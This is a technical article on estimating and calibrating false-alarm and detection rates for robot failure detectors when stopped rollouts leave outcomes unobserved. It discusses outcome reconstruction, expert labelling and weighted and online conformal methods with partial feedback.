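Recreating the scenes from many randomly chosen alarms once each gives a better estimate of precision than recreating a few many times. Ten repeats of a grip with a 70% chance of failing give a margin of error of about 28 percentage points for that grip's failure rate and no information about the other 154 alarms. Without random selection, the team will tend to pick the scenes that are easiest to rebuild, such as a block on a flat table rather than a cable caught around the gripper, and easy and hard scenes may not fail equally often.

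### Asking experts

The easiest method is to show people the recording up to the alarm and ask how likely the robot was to fail. Hospitals have tried a careful version of this method for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* uses records of 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them, treatment decisions or another fatal condition had hidden the outcome. Three to five experts separately read a summary of each of those cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital if life support had continued. The study treats these estimates as beliefs, not true outcomes, and keeps them separate from the 1,068 known outcomes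 when testing a prediction model.

This separation revealed a problem that the usual test missed. One model learned only from patients with known outcomes, and another learned to match the experts closely. The two ranked risk equally well among patients with known outcomes, with AUCs of 0.882 and 0.884. For patients with unknown outcomes, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points and the second's by 5. But the second model's probabilities were much worse for patients with known outcomes, with an average squared error of 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first.

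These data can't show whether the experts were right. Patients whose treatment stopped may really have had worse prospects, or the experts may have shared the pessimism of the doctors who treated them. Agreement between experts doesn't show that they are right, since they may all make the same mistake.

Reviewers judging whether a stopped robot would have failed should see the recording only up to the alarm and shouldn't know the detector's score or what the operator did. They should also see recordings of rollouts that ran to the end, mixed in without labels, because they may assume that something was wrong if they know every clip ends in an alarm. A probability is more useful than a yes or no. If a reviewer gives each of ten alarms a 40% chance of failure, the probabilities add up to four expected failures, while a yes-or-no rule with a 50% cut-off gives none.

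### Checking the reconstructed outcomes

Whatever method a company uses, some of its labels will be wrong. Let q be the detector's true precision, m the share of true alarms that the reconstruction labels false, and w the share of false alarms that it labels true. Then

measured precision = q × (1 − m) + (1 − q) × w

The table shows what this does to three detectors.

| True precision | Measured, if 10% of labels are wrong in both directions | Measured, if 20% of true alarms look false |
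|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 4% |
| 38.7% (the fleet) | 41% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 72% |

Labels that are right 90% of the time make a very poor detector look almost three times as precise as it is, because most of its alarms are false and a tenth of those are counted as true. For the fleet, the errors in the two directions nearly cancel. They can't cancel if they all go one way, as with a world model that shows failed grasps succeeding. The fleet would then appear to have 48 true alarms instead of 60, and a detection rate of 55%.

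A small let-through sample can measure these errors. Of the fleet's 155 flagged rollouts, 31 were randomly chosen to continue, and 12 of those failed. The company reconstructs all 155 outcomes using only data from before the alarm, even for the 31 rollouts whose outcomes it knows. Suppose the reconstruction predicts 50 failures in total, ten of them among the 31. Eight of those ten rollouts failed and two succeeded, so the reconstruction missed four of the 12 real failures.

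The reconstruction therefore predicted two failures too few in a fifth of the alarms, or about ten too few in all 155. Adding these ten gives an estimate of 50 + 5 × 2 = 60 true alarms. This is the doubly robust estimator from the previous section, with the reconstructed outcome in place of the risk model's prediction, so it is correct on average even if the reconstruction is inaccurate.

An inaccurate reconstruction adds little, though. In this example, about 30 of the 155 labels are wrong, and the 95% margin is about 21 true alarms on either side, compared with 24 without any reconstruction. If only eight labels were wrong, the margin would shrink to about 11, and the company could put the detection rate between 55% and 64%. Before spending much on a simulator, the company could use the 31 known outcomes to check whether the labels are accurate enough to be worth having.

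The sample is too small to prove that a reconstruction is reliable. Even one that gets all 12 real failures right could miss up to 22% of failures in general. The check also covers only the kinds of alarm after which the company lets the robot continue. For alarms with a person within reach of the arm, the company has to assume that the reconstruction makes errors similar to those found in the check.

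## Resetting the threshold when only some outcomes are seen

Recalibrating on a log of stopped rollouts lowers the threshold, because the log is missing rollouts that would have succeeded if the detector hadn't stopped them. If the company lets a random 20% of flagged rollouts continue, some of those successes are logged, and it can weight them to represent the ones that were stopped. The company can recalibrate monthly on the whole log or adjust the threshold slightly after every rollout.

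### Recalibrating a month at a time

The month's log holds 1,805 successes that set off no alarm and 19 that set off an alarm but continued. Each unflagged success gets a weight of 1 and each of the 19 gets a weight of 5, for a total of 1,805 + 95 = 1,900. The company sorts the successes by highest score, adds up the weights from the bottom, and puts the threshold where the sum reaches 95% of 1,900, or 1,805. That happens at the last unflagged success, so the threshold stays where it was. Without the weights, only 19 of 1,824 successes would lie above the old threshold, so the company would lower it past another 72 to reach 5%, and the true false-alarm rate would rise to 8.8%.

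Statisticians call this weighted conformal prediction. To see why it works, suppose one new success is mixed into the pool and we don't know which score is the new one. The log records every unflagged success but only one in five of the flagged ones, so a flagged score is five times as likely as an unflagged one to be the new one. The chance that the new score is above the threshold is therefore the share of the total weight above the threshold.

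Strictly, that share has to include the newcomer's own weight. The company doesn't know in advance whether that weight will be 1 or 5, so it should assume 5. The total is then 1,905, and the weight above the old threshold is 100, or 5.25%. Raising the threshold to the lowest-scoring of the 19 flagged successes reduces the weight above it to 95, or 4.99%.

A new successful rollout then sets off an alarm with probability at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration pools. This holds if the let-through probabilities are correct. The new rollout must also come from the same kind of work as the pool, because the weights correct only for the stops.

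The newcomer's weight also raises the number of successes the company needs. The detector in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* could use 19 successes at a 5% target because the newcomer was one of 20 equally weighted runs. If the newcomer has a weight of 5, the pool must weigh at least 95 for the newcomer to make up at most 5% of the total. At a let-through probability of 5%, the newcomer's weight is 20 and the pool must weigh at least 380.

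The calculation also needs one number per rollout, its highest score. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tries a simpler threshold, computed separately for each moment of the rollout, but the paper's bound on false alarms doesn't apply to that threshold.

The new threshold depends heavily on the 19 flagged successes in the pool of 1,824. In about 19 months out of 20, the draw lets between 12 and 26 good flagged rollouts continue. With 12, the flagged successes have a total weight of only 60, so the company lowers the threshold past about 33 unflagged successes, and the actual false-alarm rate becomes 6.7%. With 26, their total weight is 130, so the company raises the threshold past seven of them, and the rate becomes about 3.7%.

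Very unequal weights make this worse. A single success that had a 1% chance of continuing would make up about 5% of the pool. That is enough to raise the threshold to that rollout's score, and the detector would then almost never raise an alarm. Pooling several months steadies the threshold, provided each success keeps the weight it had when the company logged it.

### Moving the threshold after every rollout

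A monthly recalibration can't respond to a camera that someone bumps on the third of the month. Quantile tracking, which Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, build on, adjusts the threshold after each case:

new threshold = old threshold + step × (miss − a)

Here a is the tolerated error rate, and "miss" is 1 if the score was above the threshold and 0 otherwise. A miss raises the threshold by step × (1 − a), and otherwise the threshold drops by step × a. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) describes the rule as gradient descent, a method that takes small steps in the direction that reduces the error.

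For a failure detector, the error that the threshold update counts is a false alarm, so the threshold should move only after successes. With a step of 0.1 and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.095 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one success in 20 sets off an alarm.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for a detector that watches robot policies and gives a bound on its false alarms. After N successes, the share that set off an alarm is within (1 + step) / (step × N) of the target, whatever order the rollouts come in.

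The threshold's total movement equals the step times the difference between the actual and target numbers of false alarms. If scores are between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far. Above 1 there are no alarms, so it falls, and below 0 every rollout sets off an alarm, so it rises. The number of false alarms must therefore be close to the target.

With the step of 0.05 that Jadhav and colleagues used, the bound is 21/N, or about two percentage points after a thousand successes. In simulation, the false-alarm rate stayed near its target except when the lighting and the objects changed together. But they worked with recorded episodes and assumed that every outcome was available, whereas the fleet has no recorded outcome for the rollouts it stops.

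### When some outcomes are missing

Zhao and colleagues extend quantile tracking to labels that arrive only some of the time. Their method, intermittent quantile tracking, leaves the threshold alone when no label arrives. When one does arrive, it divides the step by the probability p of receiving it:

new threshold = old threshold + (step / p) × (miss − a)

The paper doesn't apply this method to failure alarms, so the adaptation below is an inference from it. An unflagged rollout always shows its outcome, so p = 1, and each unflagged success lowers the threshold by 0.005 as before. A flagged rollout shows its outcome with probability p = 0.2, so each observed false alarm raises the threshold by 0.1 / 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.475.

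If a share f of good rollouts set off an alarm, the average rise per good rollout is 0.2 × 0.475 × f = 0.095f, and the average fall is 0.005 × (1 − f). These are equal when f = 5%. The rule uses only whether a rollout set off an alarm and whether it succeeded, so the company doesn't need the scores that a stopped rollout would have reached.

Without the division, an observed false alarm would raise the threshold by only 0.095, and the rises and falls would balance at a false-alarm rate of 20.8%. A version without the division works reasonably well in Zhao and colleagues' test on stock prices. However, every label in that test had the same 10% chance of arriving, so misses and non-misses went unseen equally often, whereas in the fleet only flagged outcomes go unseen.

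If every flagged rollout stops, nothing can raise the threshold. Each unflagged success lowers it by 0.005, so a threshold that starts at 0.70 reaches zero after 140 of them. From then on, every rollout with a score above zero stops, and no more successes enter the log. Monthly recalibration on a censored log also pushes the threshold down, but this version could do so within days.

The step of 0.1 makes the arithmetic easy but is too large for real use. One observed false alarm would move a threshold of 0.70 to 1.175, above every possible score, and the detector would raise no alarms for at least the next 35 successes. A single mislabelled rollout, such as one a person rescued, would have the same effect. With a step of 0.01, the jump is only 0.0475, but the threshold takes longer to adjust to a real change. The stock-price tests show a similar trade-off, since dividing by p gave much wider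 prediction ranges when the step was large.

### What the proof covers

Zhao and colleagues state a bound that holds for any sequence of data. With a constant step and constant p, the long-run error rate differs from the target by at most (B + step / p) / (step × T), where B is the highest possible score and T is the number of cases. For the fleet, with B = 1 and p = 0.2 for flagged rollouts, the same argument gives a bound of about 15/N after N good rollouts at a step of 0.1, or 0.8 percentage points after a month. At a step of 0.01, the bound is 105/N, which is 5.5 points after a month and takes about half a year to fall below one point.

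The paper presents this as a bound on the error rate of every run, but the proof in its appendix shows only that the error rate is close to the target on average over the random draws that decide which labels arrive. The proof first averages over those draws, then drops the average on the grounds that the threshold can only move within fixed limits. The threshold does stay within those limits, but on any single run it depends only on the labels that arrived. If none arrived, the threshold would never move, and the error rate could be anything. An unlucky run can therefore miss the target by more than the bound allows.

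For the fleet, the difference is modest. The rule keeps the number of observed false alarms near 19 a month. Each false alarm has only a 20% chance of being observed, so the actual number would be about 95, with a standard deviation of about 20. Chance variation in which false alarms are observed would alone put the false-alarm rate off by about one percentage point in a typical month. Zhao and colleagues also point out that robots run for a limited time, while the guarantee applies to the long run.

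### A robot that asks for help

Zhao and colleagues built intermittent quantile tracking for a robot that learns from a person. The robot predicts its next movement and puts a range around it, and the method adjusts the width of that range so that it usually contains the movement the person would have made. When the range gets too wide, the robot asks for help. After a set of runs, it retrains on the movements the person supplied. They call the whole procedure ConformalDAgger, after DAgger, an older method of training a robot on a person's corrections.

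In the physical experiment, a seven-joint arm wiped a marker line off a whiteboard with a sponge. It had learned from 50 demonstrations of a straight wipe. During 25 further runs, the person teaching it either kept wiping straight or switched to a zigzag. With ConformalDAgger, the robot asked for help much more often after a switch, reaching about 35 time steps of requested help. Two of the three comparison methods increased their requests only slightly. The third asked for about as much help in total but did not reliably ask in every run. After retraining, ConformalDAgger produced the clearest zigzag, though Zhao and colleagues judged this by looking at the paths.

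In a simulated version, the share of time with human input rose from about 20% to 60% in the same episode when the person moved the goal for a cup. It stayed near 30% with the method that relied on disagreement between several copies of the policy.

These results don't show that the method would work on stopped rollouts, because an alarm makes a label less likely, whereas ConformalDAgger's robot gets its label, the person's movement, by asking for help. In the whiteboard experiment, the chance of getting a label was 20% when the robot was confident and 100% when it wasn't. In the fleet, it is 100% without an alarm and 20% after one. When ConformalDAgger's range is too narrow, it misses more often, which widens the range and brings in more labels, so the error tends to correct itself. A threshold that is too low in the fleet stops more rollouts, leaving a smaller share of outcomes visible.

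Like any other takeover, the person's movement also doesn't show whether the robot would have failed.

### Other kinds of partial feedback

Several other methods control an error rate when some answers are missing. Most of them produce a prediction set, a list of answers meant to contain the right one, and a miss means the right answer isn't on the list. In *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024) study a search system that shows a user a list of documents. The user picks the right document if it is on the list and otherwise reports that it is missing. With this semi-bandit feedback, the system learns which document was right only if the list included it.

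Ge and colleagues assume that all cases come independently from one unchanging distribution. Their system starts with a list of every possible answer and shortens it only as fast as is safe given the data. When the list misses the correct answer, the system uses the current threshold in place of the unknown score. The probability that the list is never too short over T cases is at least 1 − 2/T.

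In tests with 10,000 cases, the method stayed at or above its 90% target throughout. An adaptive method that updated its record of scores only when it saw the right answer fell below 90% on image labelling, document search and auction prices. This is the same drift of the censored calibration pool that occurs with robots.

The equivalent for a robot would be to start with the alarms off and lower the threshold gradually. With a 5% target and a year's worth of rollouts, the safety margin alone would keep the alarms off for about the first 4,000 successes, or two months. The larger obstacle is that Ge and colleagues always know when a miss has happened, whereas a company whose robot has been stopped does not, because the alarm may have been true.

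A cautious company could count every stopped rollout as a false alarm. The actual false-alarm rate would then be below 5%, but the company would have to cut the fleet's alarms from 155 to about 97 a month. If true and false alarms have similar scores, detection would fall from 60% to about 38%.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) uses the same feedback but doesn't assume that the data distribution stays fixed. New cases may even depend on the system's earlier choices. The method picks at random from a fixed set of candidate thresholds, favouring those that have done well. After a miss, it can also penalise every stricter threshold, since those would have missed too.

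With high probability, the long-run miss rate exceeds the target by at most an amount that shrinks as cases accumulate. But in the main test, with 200 candidate thresholds and 50,000 cases, one term of the bound alone allows a miss rate more than 30 percentage points above the target. In practice, the method did far better than the bound guarantees and approached its 15% target even when the scores kept changing. Yang and colleagues think a sharper analysis is possible. The fleet would take about two years to complete 50,000 rollouts.

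*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes all feedback on predictions. In each round the system either predicts or asks for the right answer, never both. A safety monitor for a language model can work like this, with a small program judging most prompts and a person judging the rest. The system asks at random, uses the answers to estimate how well every candidate threshold would have done, and favours the better ones. The method assumes the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so the cases can't react to what the system does.

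The expected share of rounds with a correct prediction set is at least the chosen level minus (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3), where M is the number of candidate thresholds and T is the number of rounds. A round in which the method asks for the answer counts as a miss. With 32 thresholds and the fleet's 2,000 rollouts a month, the shortfall after one month could be up to 37 points. Reducing that limit to five points would take about 840,000 rollouts, or 35 years. The method again performed better than the bound in practice. On about 15,000 prompts, it asked for roughly 5% of the answers, and its prediction sets were only somewhat larger than those of a method that saw every answer.

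| Method | What it observes | What it assumes about the data | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile tracking | Every outcome | Nothing | Long-run error rate near the target on every run |
| Zhao and colleagues | A random share of outcomes, with known probabilities | Nothing | The same, but on average over the draws |
| Ge and colleagues | The answer if it is in the set, otherwise only that there was a miss | Independent cases from one distribution | Error rate within the target at every step, with high probability |
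| Yang and colleagues | The same as Ge and colleagues | Nothing | Long-run error rate not far above the target, with high probability |
| Skalse and colleagues | The answer only when the system asks instead of predicting | Cases fixed in advance | Long-run coverage near the chosen level, on average and with high probability |

If a robot stops at every alarm, its outcome is visible exactly when there is no alarm, a case that none of these rows covers. Learning theorists call this one-sided feedback apple tasting, because only a bite shows whether an apple is good. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner gets no feedback when it predicts 0, just as the detector gets none when it raises an alarm.

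With the random draw added, the flagged rollouts fit the case that Zhao and colleagues treat, with p = 0.2. The company's choice between stopping a flagged rollout and learning how it ends also resembles the one that Skalse and colleagues describe. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) gives another method for feedback that is only sometimes available, and this method can also use prior knowledge about the threshold.

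Even without a draw, the company can control the share of unflagged rollouts that fail. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) gives an update of this kind for a system that sees outcomes only for the cases it selects, which here are the rollouts that run without an alarm. With a target of 2% and a step of 0.01, each unflagged failure would lower the alarm threshold by 0.0098 and each unflagged success would raise it by 0.0002. The current rate is 2.2%, so the threshold would fall slightly.

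But the detector might be stopping hundreds of good rollouts to keep that rate down. The threshold can also fall below every score, and then no rollout finishes and nothing can raise it again. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026), which studies a related rule, specifies what the system should do when the threshold reaches either end of its range. For a robot, that could mean running the detector without letting it stop the robot until some rollouts have finished.

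### What a controlled false-alarm rate leaves open

A long-run average false-alarm rate does not give the chance of a false alarm on any one rollout. Suppose 190 of the fleet's 1,900 good rollouts involve glass jars, and half of those set off an alarm while none of the others do. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%, but the detector stops half the good attempts in a jar-packing cell. Separate thresholds for jars and other objects would help, but each would have to be set from its own let-through successes, and the fleet has only 19 of those a month in total.

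The average can also hide changes over time, because the errors can cancel if the threshold is too low for a week and too high for the next two. Ge and colleagues saw their comparison method swing back and forth in this way. Jadhav and colleagues' bound is also cumulative, so it doesn't guarantee the target rate after each change in lighting or objects.

A steady false-alarm rate also doesn't limit the number of missed failures, because the rule, like the original calibration, uses no data from failures. If the fleet's detector began to score at random, missed failures would rise from 40 to 95 a month while the false-alarm rate, which the company is controlling, stayed the same.

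Something close to this happened in recordings of four policies on physical arms. A detector's AUC was 0.62 on the task it had learned from, but fell to 0.536, little better than chance, after a switch to another task or policy version. Moving the threshold can't improve the detector's ranking. Jadhav and colleagues instead refit the last layer of the detector's network after every rollout, which gave an AUC of 0.656 after the switch. That update uses the outcome of every rollout, so in the fleet, where only some outcomes are seen, it would need weighting too.

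The company could instead apply the intermittent rule to failures, though this is again an inference that Zhao and colleagues didn't test. To hold the detection rate at 60% with a step of 0.1, each missed failure would lower the threshold by 0.06 and each let-through failure would raise it by 0.2. In an average month, the changes from 40 missed failures and 12 let-through ones cancel exactly. But the fleet has only about 100 failures a month, so the bound after one month is 15 percentage points. One threshold also can't hold both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, so if the detector's ranking gets worse, the company has to choose between more false alarms and more missed failures.
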